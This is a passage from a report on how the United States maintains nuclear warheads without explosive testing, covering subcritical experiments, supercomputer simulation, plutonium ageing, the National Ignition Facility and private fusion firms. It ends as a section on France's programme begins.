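In the testing era, instruments could measure the same quantity from the gamma rays of a nuclear explosion. A subcritical experiment produces too few fissions for that, so ZEUS adds neutrons. NNSA had built similar neutron sources before but had never aimed one at an implosion, and the burst has to arrive at exactly the right moment. If ZEUS works, designers will be able to compare the nuclear behaviour of old and new plutonium, or of two designs, without a nuclear explosion.

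Scorpius will take X-ray images that DARHT and Cygnus cannot. The accelerator is about 400 feet long and fires four pulses of electrons in quick succession, which are converted into X-rays to produce four images of plutonium late in its implosion. Its designers expect to use it on full weapon assemblies with too little plutonium or compression for a chain reaction. All of its parts have to go down a mine lift, in some places with less than an inch of clearance.

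### Late and over budget

The table compares the cost estimates for both machines in GAO's 2023 review with those in its *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), which come from the Energy Department's budget request for fiscal year 2026. The years in the table are fiscal years.

| Project | Estimate in 2023 review | Estimate in 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpius accelerator | $1.8 billion, complete in 2030 | $2.23 billion, complete in 2033 |
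| Tunnels and utilities for Scorpius | $610 million, complete in 2027 | $876 million, complete in 2030 |
| Tunnels and other works for ZEUS | $50 million to $126 million, complete in 2026 | $233 million, complete in 2030 |

Together the three projects will cost about $3.3 billion. In 2023 NNSA expected the ZEUS machine itself to cost another $70 million.

In February 2022 NNSA found that the tunnel set aside for ZEUS was too narrow. The designers had changed the machine, and nobody was responsible for checking that the new design would fit. The extra mining delayed the planned chain-reaction measurements by nearly three years. The first estimate for the ZEUS works had been only $17.2 million.

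GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise*, a February 2026 review of NNSA's big construction projects, traced the overruns on Scorpius to several causes. The first estimate left out necessary work, including some integration and testing, and equipment prices rose. NNSA also asked for $125 million less for the accelerator in fiscal year 2025 so that it could pay for more urgent projects. The contractor digging the tunnels had little experience managing major construction, and a dispute over the fire-extinguishing system halted design work for four months.

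The delay matters because NNSA had told Congress it needed data from the new machines to finish assessing the W87-1, a warhead that will replace an ageing type on land-based missiles. In 2023 NNSA required both machines by 2030, but Scorpius will now arrive about three years late. The laboratories may be able to certify the warhead without Scorpius, in which case the machine was less necessary than NNSA claimed. Otherwise, the substitute for testing is not yet good enough for the arsenal the United States is building.

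### Maintaining warheads and designing them

The laboratories use subcritical experiments to work on new warhead designs, although most official descriptions present the experiments as a way to maintain existing warheads. Candace Joggerst, who designs primaries at Los Alamos, planned to use the experiment scheduled for early 2026 to try out one of her own designs for the first time. She told Gibson that "there is no substitute for actual data". According to Exchange Monitor, Robert Webster, the laboratory's deputy director for weapons, said that the new machines would give designers more options for the W93, a planned Navy warhead, and that without the machines the military might have to change its requirements for the warhead.

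Subcritical experiments therefore reduce two drawbacks of restraint, lost confidence and forgone capability, but they help much more with the first. An experiment can show whether a new primary implodes as its designer predicted and how close the plutonium comes to a chain reaction. The rest of the case for the design has to come from simulation and from its resemblance to designs that worked in nuclear tests. A radically new weapon would lack that resemblance. ZEUS and Scorpius will let designers move further from the tested designs than they can now, though nobody has shown publicly how much further.

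### Test-site skills and foreign suspicion

The experiments also keep people in practice. After the first ones, Cosimi said "we proved we could do this and keep the testing capability alive". Crews still mine tunnels, assemble devices, run cables to instruments and count down to a shot that nobody can repeat if the recording fails. Frankle sees a "definite overlap" between these skills and those used in the old underground tests. PULSE thus helps to maintain the basic ability to resume testing that Clinton's third safeguard promised, which makes the halt easier to accept for American sceptics who fear that the country could not test again if it had to. The practice also partly addresses the 1987 warning about weapon scientists' judgment, although a designer who has seen only subcritical experiments has never had a prediction of nuclear yield proved wrong.

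To a foreign government, the same activity can look like preparation for a nuclear test, because it involves new shafts and chemical explosions at a site where the United States set off more than 900 nuclear devices. The work is still expanding. In December 2025 officials approved the early safety design for a project to build new access to PULSE, according to the *NNSS Report for January 2026* (2026) from DNFSB, the federal board that oversees safety at weapons sites. Foreign governments cannot demand an inspection, because the test-ban treaty is not in force. A seismic station would help little, because an experiment that stayed just below a chain reaction would shake the ground almost as much as one that went slightly past it. ZEUS will make the measurement that would distinguish the two, but the data will go to the weapons laboratories.

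An explosion at the site on 30 September 2026 illustrates the suspicion. NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off chemical explosives underground, without plutonium, to improve the country's ability to detect small nuclear explosions. It wanted to learn how to detect a "decoupled" test, in which the tester muffles the seismic signal, usually by firing the device in a large cavity. Washington had accused China earlier in the year of carrying out such a test in June 2020. According to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (Singh, 2026), China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to invent excuses for new American tests. The experiment was meant to help enforce the ban, but it took place at a former nuclear test site, in support of an accusation that China already saw as a pretext for testing there.

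NNSA has tried to reduce the doubt by letting outsiders in. *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment* (Kimball, 2024) includes a photograph of a November 2023 visit to the zero room at PULSE, where NNSA answered questions about Cygnus from experts from non-governmental groups. Visitors can see that the room is built for steel vessels and X-ray machines and is too small for a full nuclear test, but not how close the plutonium came to a chain reaction in any particular shot. Withholding whether an experiment has happened, as in 2025, undoes some of the good such visits do, and does more harm when officials are talking about testing again. When President Trump called for nuclear tests that autumn, his energy secretary explained that he meant "noncritical explosions", which made a routine experiment sound like a response to a threat.

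## Supercomputer simulation and the ageing warhead

Subcritical experiments cannot reproduce the later stages of a warhead's explosion, so American weapon scientists simulate those stages on supercomputers. Simulation is therefore the part of stockpile stewardship that comes closest to replacing nuclear tests, and its value depends on how scientists check the results.

### How a simulation replaces a test

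Ernest Moniz, then energy secretary, described the method at the programme's twentieth anniversary, according to Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015). Scientists break the explosion into its component processes, such as the flow of shocked metal or the movement of X-rays through hot material, and check a computer model of each against laboratory measurements. They then combine the models to simulate the whole explosion and compare the result with those of past nuclear tests.

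The laboratory data and the test records make up for each other's weaknesses. Little information escapes from inside an exploding warhead. A test therefore let designers work out the yield and a few other overall features but, as Miller explains, rarely showed why the device behaved as it did. Laboratory experiments provide the missing detail, but each covers only part of the explosion.

During the testing era, designers made up for gaps in their physics by calibrating the code, adjusting numbers in it until its result matched a particular test. Two tests of the same design family often needed different adjustments. A code tuned this way reproduces the old test, but that is a weak reason to trust its answer for a warhead nobody has exploded. Miller reports that designers have since replaced some of these numbers with models built on measured data. They now check a simulation against all the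 tests of a broad category of warheads at once, often with little recalibration.

In 2015 Frank Klotz, then head of NNSA, said that the laboratories could simulate "every aspect of a nuclear weapon". Mark Schneider, who advocates renewed testing, argues that nobody can verify such predictions without nuclear tests. Miller answers that the laboratories make these predictions regularly and check their codes against the test records. That answer is incomplete, because the people who write the codes already know how every old test turned out, and matching a known result is easier than predicting an unknown one.

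The laboratories do make some real predictions. *Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship* (Jeanloz, 2000) describes how scientists simulate a subcritical experiment beforehand and then compare the forecast with the measurements. This comparison can reveal a bad model of the implosion, but it does not test the predicted yield.

### Comparing margin with uncertainty

To certify a warhead, designers need to know that its primary will be strong enough to set off the secondary, but they do not need to know the warhead's exact yield. Jeanloz writes that above this threshold, the secondary gives its full or nearly full yield under a wide range of conditions. If the primary is too weak, the weapon can fail altogether.

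The laboratories therefore compare the primary's performance margin, M, with the uncertainty, U, which is how far off their figures could be. They want M to be comfortably larger than U, so that the warhead would still work even if all the errors ran in the wrong direction.

Ageing can reduce the margin M and raise the uncertainty U. In an invented example, the primary should give at least 8 units of yield and the secondary needs 5, so M is 3. If U is 1.5, the ratio of M to U is 2. Old plutonium then lowers the expected yield to 7, which cuts M to 2, and U rises to 2 because scientists know less about old plutonium than new. The ratio falls to 1, and the laboratory can no longer be confident, even though the warhead might still work.

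A laboratory in that position can raise M, for example by changing the boost gas, or reduce U with better experiments and codes. JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009) judged this method a suitable basis for certifying warheads. The method's weak point is U, which can include only the errors that scientists have thought of, so Miller's concern about overconfidence at the laboratories matters most there.

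### The computing target of 1993

The laboratories needed far faster computers partly because old warheads are irregular. A designer can treat a new warhead as nearly symmetrical and simulate it in two dimensions. A crack or a patch of corrosion breaks the symmetry, so the simulation has to be three-dimensional, which takes much more computation.

In 1993 the planners estimated that they had ten years before the designers with test experience retired. In that time they needed to build computers 10,000 times faster than the fastest then in existence, and a million times faster than the machines designers ordinarily used. Reis and colleagues give the goal as 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Computer speeds were then doubling about every 18 months, which would have brought about a 100-fold gain in ten years. The target required a doubling every nine months.

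The Energy Department set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative for this purpose and worked with computer companies on machines that divided a calculation among thousands of processors, compared with a handful in earlier supercomputers. The three laboratories took turns buying the next, larger machine. They also had to rewrite their software. Charles McMillan, the director of Los Alamos, recalled that the staff had been expert on the old machines but at first could not run their weapon calculations on the new ones.

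Livermore's Blue Gene/L passed 100 teraflops in 2005, ten years after the programme began and twelve years after the planners made their estimate. By 2016 Livermore's Sequoia, with more than 1.5 million processor cores, ran at 17 petaflops, 170 times the 100-teraflop goal. El Capitan, also at Livermore, took first place in the TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers in November 2024 with about 1.7 exaflops, more than 17,000 times the goal.

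The computing programme thus passed its target by a wide margin. But a faster computer only solves the equations in finer detail, and the result will still be wrong if an equation describes old plutonium wrongly. Two cases show how much the improvements in computing have helped. Scientists have solved a puzzle in the old test data, but they have not finished studying how plutonium ages.

### The missing energy

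In the 1960s Livermore developed its first codes for simulating a nuclear explosion in two dimensions. When designers applied the codes to past tests, the calculations implied that the tests had violated the conservation of energy. Weapon scientists called this the energy balance problem, and they could not solve it for decades.

The warheads worked anyway, and as long as testing continued, a designer who distrusted the code could explode the device to check. Once testing stopped, the laboratories had to rely on the codes, which made an error this basic much more serious. A solution came from new theory, better simulation and experiments to check them. Omar Hurricane, a Livermore physicist, received the Energy Department's Lawrence Award for 2009 for his leading part in this work. Bruce Goodwin, a senior manager of Livermore's weapons work, said the result was a physics-based model that could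 predict warhead performance across a wide range of conditions, according to Physics Today's *LLNL physicist Omar Hurricane wins prestigious E. O. Lawrence award*.

This case is the best public evidence that simulation can add to what scientists learned from tests. After 1992, they used old test records to learn something they had not learned from more than a thousand explosions. The case also shows that matching old tests proves little by itself, because designers had spent decades calibrating codes that got the energy wrong. Outsiders cannot judge how complete the solution is, because most of the programme's successes remain classified.

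### What happens to plutonium as it ages

The old test records help much less with ageing, because today's pits are older than any the United States exploded. The country has made few pits since 1989, and GAO reported in 2024 that most of those in the stockpile were at least 30 years old.

The plutonium in a pit decays slowly, with a half-life of about 24,000 years, but each decay damages the surrounding metal. The atom emits a helium nucleus and turns into uranium, which recoils and knocks some 2,500 atoms out of position. Jeanloz estimates that this displaces about a tenth of the atoms every year. The helium collects in tiny bubbles. Scientists worried that the crystal structure would break down, or that the bubbles would merge into larger holes and make the metal swell and weaken.

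Plutonium mostly repairs itself, as displaced atoms tend to settle back into regular positions. X-ray studies of plutonium more than 30 years old found that its crystal structure had become more regular with age. Reis and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the bubbles had multiplied but that nobody had yet seen them merge into large holes. Jeanloz reports that the chemical explosive around the pit improves with age on key measures of performance.

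To study how plutonium will behave at ages it has not yet reached, the laboratories add a little plutonium-238 to samples. It decays almost 300 times faster than the usual kind, so the samples accumulate decades of damage in a few years. According to GAO, the oldest naturally aged plutonium is about 65 years old, while the artificially aged samples have the equivalent of 150 years or more of ageing.

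### How long pits last

Estimates of pit lifetime rose as this work went on. In 2000 specialists agreed that pits were stable for at least 50 to 60 years. In October 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that most types would last 85 years or more. JASON reviewed their work and put the figure for most types at 100 years or more. NNSA said it had proposed or begun countermeasures for the types with shorter lifetimes. By 2012 Livermore had examined samples with an equivalent age of 150 years and found no unexpected problems.

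In 2014 the defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, still told Congress that ageing was one reason the country needed new pits, but the basis for his concern was classified, according to Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*. JASON reviewed the question again in a short 2019 letter, which NNSA (2020) forwarded to the Senate. The panel saw no impending problem. But experiments over the previous decade had found changes in both naturally and artificially aged plutonium, and JASON thought the laboratories had given the subject too little priority. It also warned that the codes might be "out of their domain of validity" for aged pits.

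That warning affects the whole method, because designers have checked their codes against tests of fairly new pits. A simulation of an old pit is therefore an extrapolation, even if nobody has changed the warhead. In 2021 NNSA began a ten-year research plan, at a cost of about $1 billion, to fill this gap in the evidence.

In *Plutonium Aging* (2026), JASON assessed the first five years of that plan and found that plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes so far "do not call into question present weapons performance". The laboratories are on track to produce new margin and uncertainty figures by fiscal year 2030 that show how each warhead type changes with age. JASON also warned against statistical studies of historical data not collected for this purpose, calling some of these studies difficult and risky.

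The main gap is in knowledge of how old plutonium behaves in the last moments of an implosion. Reis and colleagues admitted in 2016 that the laboratories lacked complete data on this, and ZEUS and Scorpius, the machines meant to supply the data, are late. JASON wants the first experiments with them before 2030 if possible, and by 2035 at the latest.

### Whether the country needs new pits

These findings have fed a dispute about making new plutonium pits. NNSA plans to make 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*, reports that the agency's working estimate for the Savannah River plant is $25 billion, with completion between late 2031 and mid-2035. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that NNSA is cutting corners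 on safety to fix a problem that leading scientists say does not exist.

JASON sees no present fault in the warheads, but it recommends building the ability to make pits in case ageing becomes a problem later. A plutonium factory takes a long time to build, and JASON estimated in 2019 that even if all went well, some pits in the stockpile would be 80 years old by the time the country could make new ones. That is close to the laboratories' 85-year figure, though well short of JASON's own 100 years. Ageing is therefore a reason to have a factory, but it doesn't explain the hurry to build one. The hurry has more to do with new warheads, since Los Alamos is making its first new pits for the W87-1.

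### Life extension

Ageing moves a warhead away from the design that the laboratories tested, and so can the repairs. A life extension programme refurbishes an existing warhead type so that it can serve for another 20 or 30 years. NNSA distinguishes three approaches:

- **Refurbishment** replaces worn parts with nearly identical ones.
- **Reuse** puts surplus pits and secondaries from other warhead types into the weapon.
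- **Replacement** uses parts of modern design, which can be easier to make and leave larger margins.

The early programmes were all refurbishments. They mostly dealt with the non-nuclear parts, though some, including those for two versions of the B61 bomb, also dealt with the secondary. None had altered a primary by 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades*. The laboratories finished work on the W87, a missile warhead, then moved on to the Navy's W76 and the B61-12, which combines four versions of the B61 into one.

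JASON's 2009 study found no evidence that the accumulated changes had made certification riskier, and it concluded that the laboratories could maintain the existing warheads for decades by the same means. But it also noted that the military had changed its requirements for some warheads to keep them certified, because a better understanding of the original weapons had shown that they never quite met the old requirements.

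The panel thought that a design's safety depended on its details and the size of its margin and uncertainty, not on which of the three approaches it used. But it said that some reuse and replacement options would require a better understanding of boosting, which happens after the point where subcritical experiments stop.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

In the mid-2000s Congress asked NNSA to find out whether it could use the new tools to produce an entire replacement warhead without a nuclear test. Cold War designers had made warheads as small and light as possible, which left thin margins and required materials that were toxic or hard to work with. The Reliable Replacement Warhead would be somewhat larger and heavier in exchange for wider margins, simpler manufacture and safety features that did not fit in the old designs.

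A House committee specified from the start that the warhead must meet only existing military requirements and stay within design parameters that past tests had validated. Los Alamos and Livermore submitted competing designs, and NNSA chose Livermore's in March 2007, partly because it was more closely linked to past tests. Livermore's designers had started from a warhead that the lab exploded in the 1980s but that never entered service.

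Even so, Congress refused to fund further development in 2008, and President Obama's first budget ended the work. Sidney Drell, who had chaired JASON's reviews in the 1990s, argued with the diplomat James Goodby that an untested design was unlikely to be more reliable than an arsenal backed by more than 1,000 tests. Other critics saw the program as an excuse to design new weapons and keep the laboratories busy, and expected it to damage American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

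Drell and Goodby's objection is strong, but it depends on the old warheads staying close to what the laboratories tested. The old warheads' advantage shrinks with each decade of ageing and each refurbishment. A new design with a large margin could in principle carry less risk than an old one with a thin margin and many changes. JASON's 2009 finding suggests that the old warheads were still far from being the riskier choice when Congress made its decision.

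The analysis outlived the project, since Reis and colleagues say that much of it proved useful for life extension.

### Where preserving becomes designing

The question of new warhead designs, which Congress closed in 2008, is open again. Miller says the designs the laboratories are now starting fall within a well-tested "design space" and would have about the same size, weight and yield as existing warheads, though he accepts that one could call them new. The W87-1 is a modified version of the W87. The W93, for the Navy, is at an earlier stage.

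Miller's condition that changes must stay close to tested designs is less strict than it sounds, because designers tested more than the finished warheads. From the late 1960s they also exploded devices with deliberately varied materials and engineering tolerances, to find out where the technology began to fail. A design can therefore fall between two tested ones without matching either.

Miller himself worked on a design that left that region. In 1974 he joined a Livermore group that was designing the secondary for a bomb called the B77. The design used new concepts that the available tools could not handle, and it did not perform as expected. Miller took over the group, which designed, built and tested a completely new version that worked, all in about four months. He tells the story to show how fast the weapons complex used to move. It also shows why testing mattered, since a team that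 made such a mistake today could not discover it by exploding the device.

New parts are a poor sign that work on a warhead has gone beyond preserving it, because even a faithful refurbishment uses many of them. Added military capability is a better sign for some purposes. The B61-13 belongs to a long-tested family of bombs, and its physics is familiar. But it has a higher yield than the B61-12, and the Pentagon wants it for hard and large targets, so it gives the military an option that refurbishment alone would not have. NNSA (2026) announced in September that it had finished making the bomb's secondaries. The W93, by contrast, could use an unfamiliar design for an existing military role.

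The useful measure for certification is how far a warhead has moved from the tested designs, which happens by degrees. In its 2019 letter, JASON said that a laboratory worried about an ageing pit could raise the margin by modifying the explosive around it, but advised care because the change might move the weapon away from the tests that certified it. Even a change made purely to preserve the warhead could therefore produce a design nobody had exploded.

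Better simulation also makes designers willing to depart further from tested warheads. A code that matches the tests of a single warhead supports small changes to that warhead, while a code that matches the tests of a whole category supports new combinations within it. Miller considers this an achievement of the programme, since it lets the laboratories make extensive modifications at acceptable risk. As the codes improve, however, more changes count as preserving a warhead rather than designing a new one, and the laboratories that want to build the new warheads judge which changes qualify. The outside review that Miller recommends would check that judgment, and would be most useful before the W87-1 and the W93 enter the stockpile.

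## The National Ignition Facility

Computer models of a warhead's later stages need measurements of matter far hotter and denser than chemical explosives can produce. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), the giant laser that Reis's team planned for Livermore, supplies some of them. In the 1990s, critics of stockpile stewardship argued that NIF was the project least needed to maintain the warheads. NIF has now run long enough to judge whether they were right.

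### How the laser makes fusion

NIF aims 192 laser beams at a gold cylinder a few millimetres long. The cylinder, which physicists call a hohlraum, holds a capsule of frozen deuterium and tritium. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, explained the process in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026):

1. The beams heat the inside of the cylinder, which gives off X-rays.
2. The X-rays heat the outside of the capsule until it blows off.
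3. The recoil drives the rest of the capsule inward and squeezes the fuel.
4. Nuclei in the hot centre fuse into helium and release neutrons. If the fuel is dense enough, it traps the helium nuclei, which heat it further and cause more fusion.

Ignition occurs when fusion releases more energy than the laser delivered to the target. Even then, the facility uses far more energy than it produces, because firing the laser takes about a hundred times the energy that reaches the target, according to GAO.

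Most of the energy in a nuclear weapon comes from matter in conditions similar to those NIF creates. NIF's arrangement also resembles a warhead's, in which X-rays from the primary set off the secondary, and deuterium and tritium burn when the primary is boosted. But NIF involves no chain reaction in plutonium, and its capsule is tiny compared with the parts of a warhead, so scientists have to rely on their codes to apply its results at full scale.

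### Late construction and the missed goal of 2012

In mid-1999 the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, announced that NIF was "on time and on budget". Less than three months later his department admitted that it was two years late and could go up to $350 million over budget, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Dept. Admits Laser Program Has Major Flaws* (1999). By August 2000 the estimate was $3.3 billion, with completion in 2008, six years late. GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) blamed poor management at Livermore and weak oversight by the department. The laboratory's project team had too little experience of large, complex projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Ignition Facility*. An advisory task force concluded that "no one gets a passing grade on NIF management", as quoted in AIP's *Reports Blame Mismanagement for NIF Delay and Cost Overruns*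 (2000).

Livermore finished the laser in 2009 for $3.5 billion. That was $1.4 billion more than the estimate when construction began in 1997, according to Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010). Some accounts give an original price of just over $1 billion, which probably covers construction alone.

The delays also matter for the annual warhead assessments, which depend on laboratories reporting bad news promptly. The energy secretary heard the bad news about this project late. Warheads, however, get closer scrutiny than the building project did, because a rival laboratory checks each design team's conclusions.

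The next goal was ignition by September 2012, a year later than planned. The cost of the experiments had grown by a quarter, to about $2 billion. Designers had predicted from their codes that the laser would be powerful enough, but the campaign ended without ignition, and its best shots released less than one per cent as much energy as the laser supplied. The researchers found that the capsules imploded unevenly. Small flaws in each capsule, and marks left by the thin film that held it in place, also grew as it collapsed, mixing capsule material into the fuel and cooling it.

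Scientists had long been optimistic about laser fusion. John Nuckolls, the Livermore physicist who proposed the method in the 1960s, estimated that it would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy, but it eventually took about two million. The National Academy of Sciences wrote in 1997 that ignition "appears likely", but Miller reports that its panel privately put the chances at 50 per cent.

### Ignition and the record since

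After 2012 Livermore's researchers spent a decade changing the capsule, the cylinder and the timing of the laser pulse. A shot in 2021 released more than a megajoule (a million joules), still less than the laser had delivered. On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, according to heise online's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion*. The table adds later shots from a list by IFPiLM, a Polish fusion research institute. Gain is the fusion energy divided by the laser energy.

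| Shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| 8 October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 30 October 2023 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| November 2024 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

As of March 2026, the April 2025 shot still held NIF's record for fusion energy (Evangelista, 2026, *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*). That shot used the same improved target design as the February 2025 shot but released over 70 per cent more energy, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes to a better-made target and better laser delivery. Small differences between shots therefore still have large effects, and NIF's managers list understanding them among their priorities for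 the next decade.

The record shot released as much energy as about 4.5 pounds of TNT. That is slightly more than the four-pound limit on the hydronuclear tests that American negotiators gave up in 1995. The zero-yield rule does not cover laser targets, so it does not limit the energy of laboratory fusion.

Debris from high-energy shots damaged the laser's final optics, so Livermore cut the maximum energy from 2.2 megajoules to 1.9 while it refurbished the 32 worst-affected beamlines. In *National Ignition Facility Update*, the facility's director, Brunton (2026), blamed delays in maintenance funding. He expected to return to 2.05 megajoules in the last quarter of fiscal year 2026 and to consider 2.2 the following year. According to GAO, ageing equipment had already reduced the number of experiments in 2023, when NIF fired 311 shots instead of the planned 380.

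In April 2026 NNSA approved the basic plan for upgrading the laser to 2.6 megajoules (NNSA 2026). The builders left space for seven slabs of amplifying glass in each beamline but installed only five, so the project will add the other two. Livermore expects the upgraded laser to produce more than 30 megajoules of fusion energy per shot. In 2023 NNSA estimated that an upgrade would cost $200 million to $300 million. By July 2026 the estimate was $535 million to $1 billion, with completion between fiscal years 2031 and 2035, according to GAO.

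### Whether the warheads need it

Before NIF opened, Anne Fitzpatrick and Ivan Oelrich concluded in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Stockpile Stewardship Program* that the government could end it without reducing confidence in the existing warheads. They credited the programme's X-ray machine and supercomputers with real contributions, but found NIF's connection to stewardship "at best indirect".

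The annual assessments suggest that the stockpile could be maintained without either nuclear testing or ignition. The laboratory directors found no need for a nuclear test in the years before NIF opened, or in the 13 years it ran without achieving ignition. The assessments are weaker evidence on whether the laser itself was needed, because most of its shots do not aim at ignition and the directors may have relied on data from those shots.

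Miller credits NIF with testing materials, checking codes, attracting scientists and training their judgment. He is a former director of Livermore and once ran the programme that built the laser, so he has an interest in its reputation. The public evidence is much stronger for some of these benefits than for others.

**Testing materials.** On 1 October 2025 Livermore exposed small samples of weapons-grade plutonium to the neutrons from a shot that released 3.6 megajoules. Some samples came from an old W87 pit and some from a new pit for the W87-1. The experiment provided data on whether the warhead would survive a nearby nuclear explosion, but Livermore's public account does not give the results. Brunton counts the shot as support for certifying the W87-1. The United States once answered such questions with nuclear tests like the one in the Nevada tunnel in 1972, and NIF has now taken over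 part of that role.

Other machines can do much of the ordinary materials work, including the Omega laser at the University of Rochester, a gas gun that fires projectiles at plutonium, and Sandia's Z machine, which squeezes material with powerful electric currents. None can match the burst of neutrons from an igniting capsule. The plutonium shot does not contradict Fitzpatrick and Oelrich's judgment, which was about existing warheads. NIF's best-documented contribution is to the W87-1, a warhead that did not exist when they made that judgment.

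**Checking codes.** NIF can prove a code wrong, as nuclear tests used to. Before the failure of 2012, designers had simulated the capsule's implosion in detail, and the experiment contradicted their simulations. Scientists also use the laser to test particular parts of the physics. For example, they measure how strongly hot iron absorbs X-rays, to check surprising results from the Z machine. In June 2025 scientists achieved ignition with a cylinder that had windows to let some X-rays out. The laboratories want to use those X-rays to study materials outside the cylinder, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach* (2025).

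It is less clear how much confidence in a warhead these successes justify. A code that now correctly predicts how a millimetre-sized capsule behaves could still be wrong about a much larger device that starts with a plutonium chain reaction. The laboratories also solved the energy balance problem, their best-known success with simulation, more than a decade before NIF achieved ignition. Outsiders cannot tell how much NIF's data has changed the margins and uncertainties of particular warheads, because those figures are secret.

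**Attracting scientists.** Miller calls NIF a "magnet" for talent. The Federation of American Scientists was "deeply skeptical" of this, citing anecdotal evidence that new scientists preferred universities and industry. It also pointed out that most of the money went to engineering problems such as clean rooms and power supplies, which had nothing to do with weapons or basic physics. The government could have paid for university research directly.

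NIF draws researchers from outside. More than 150 people attended the 2026 meeting for users of NIF and a smaller Livermore laser, and university scientists run experiments there on subjects such as the interiors of stars. But the weapons programme gains only if some of them join it and stay, and there are no public figures on that. Meanwhile, *Fusion energy's pivot to nuclear weapons* (Dinneen, 2026) reports that several leading fusion researchers have left the national laboratories for start-ups that pay better.

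Miller says that NIF teaches scientists to question their assumptions. The public record of predictions supports him. The scientists expected ignition, publicly failed to achieve it and spent ten years finding out why. Unlike a subcritical experiment, a NIF shot can prove a predicted yield wrong, and a designer may see this happen several times a year. This makes NIF the closest thing in the programme to the "final exams" that Reis and colleagues described. However, it tests scientists in a field related to warhead design, and some of them never work on warheads.

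The evidence supports Fitzpatrick and Oelrich's narrow conclusion about the old warheads but not a general case for closing NIF today. NIF costs about $400 million a year to run, and the W87-1 now depends on it for some of its data. It also gives designers a rare chance to find out that their predictions are wrong. Nobody has shown publicly that these benefits are worth the cost, or that a smaller set of machines could not provide most of them.

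### Private fusion machines

NIF's successes have led its managers to set a long-term goal of building a facility that can release more than 200 megajoules of fusion energy per shot, over 20 times the record. According to GAO, NNSA says such a facility would close "significant gaps" in the study of weapons physics. NNSA is considering both lasers and electrical machines like Z. It has also looked at overhauling Z for $300 million to $500 million, but that plan had no funding in May 2025.

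A private company, Pacific Fusion, may get there first. In August 2026 the three-year-old start-up began building a machine in Albuquerque, a short drive from Z, that will squeeze fusion fuel with electrical pulses from 156 modules, each the size of a shipping container. The company hopes the machine will be the first fusion system to release more energy than its whole facility uses. According to a Wall Street Journal article that appears in nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), the developers also plan to expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast there by the end of the decade.

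On 25 August, NNSA signed a memorandum of understanding with the company on high-yield fusion research (NNSA, 2026). The memorandum provides no money, and any project or funding will need a separate agreement. The company's technology already overlaps with the government's. In July, the company announced that a prototype designed and built at Livermore had passed a milestone (POWER, 2026).

Pacific Fusion is privately funded, and its machine will not generate electricity. A power plant would have to reload and fire about once a second, which nobody knows how to do. Dinneen points out that the company could instead lease or sell its machine to the government for weapons research. Other start-ups see the same market. Fuse, which has research agreements with NNSA laboratories, quotes a former head of NNSA on its website about "massive revenue through nuclear effects testing along the way". Proctor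 (2026), in *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*, reports that Fuse's record is 1.27 trillion neutrons in one shot, which corresponds to less than four joules of fusion energy. NIF's record is about two million times larger.

These firms grew partly out of the search for substitutes for testing. Since the 1990s the government has paid for the research and machines that commercial fusion now draws on, and for training many of its people. Two former directors of Sandia argued in July 2026 that the government should use the boom to bring money and talent back into weapons research. China's investment in fusion adds to the pressure. Pacific Fusion's co-founder, Keith LeChien, told the Journal that the company was watching China's pace and meant to stay ahead.

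Substitutes for testing also create demand for more facilities and staff inside the weapons programme. NNSA's 2024 plan listed 46 investments in research facilities over 20 years, 35 of them new buildings. The laboratory directors helped to rank these investments, and 33 were rated highly important, according to GAO. The laboratories and other sites also asked for $1.2 billion a year for extra research staff, which was more than NNSA had expected to spend on additional staff, equipment and facilities together. Officials doubted the figures, partly because the sites had interpreted the question differently.

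The new machines are only one source of this demand. NNSA is working on five warhead programmes at once, Russia and China are both nuclear rivals, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. New warheads raise questions that the old ones did not. But the argument from "gaps" can always justify another machine, because every laboratory machine falls short of a nuclear explosion. A 30-megajoule laser will leave a gap that justifies a 200-megajoule one, which will also leave a gap.

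The growing demand makes the testing halt easier for the laboratories to accept, because they have modern machines to use and plan. It also weakens the halt as a limit on new weapons. A Sandia researcher told Dinneen that access to high fusion yields could help the laboratories prepare for later changes to warhead designs. If Pacific Fusion never sells electricity, it will own a billion-dollar machine whose most likely customer is the weapons programme, and it will have commercial reasons to argue that the warheads need it.

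## France's Simulation programme

Whereas President Clinton gave up the last 15 tests that Congress had allowed him, France carried out its last six in 1995 and 1996 and used five of them to prepare its scientists for working without tests. The weapons division of the atomic energy commission (CEA), which designs all French warheads, had begun in 1989 to consider which laboratory experiments could replace tests. In 1991 it started a preparatory programme with the defence ministry's agreement, and in 1996 France launched the full version, called Simulation.

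### The last six tests

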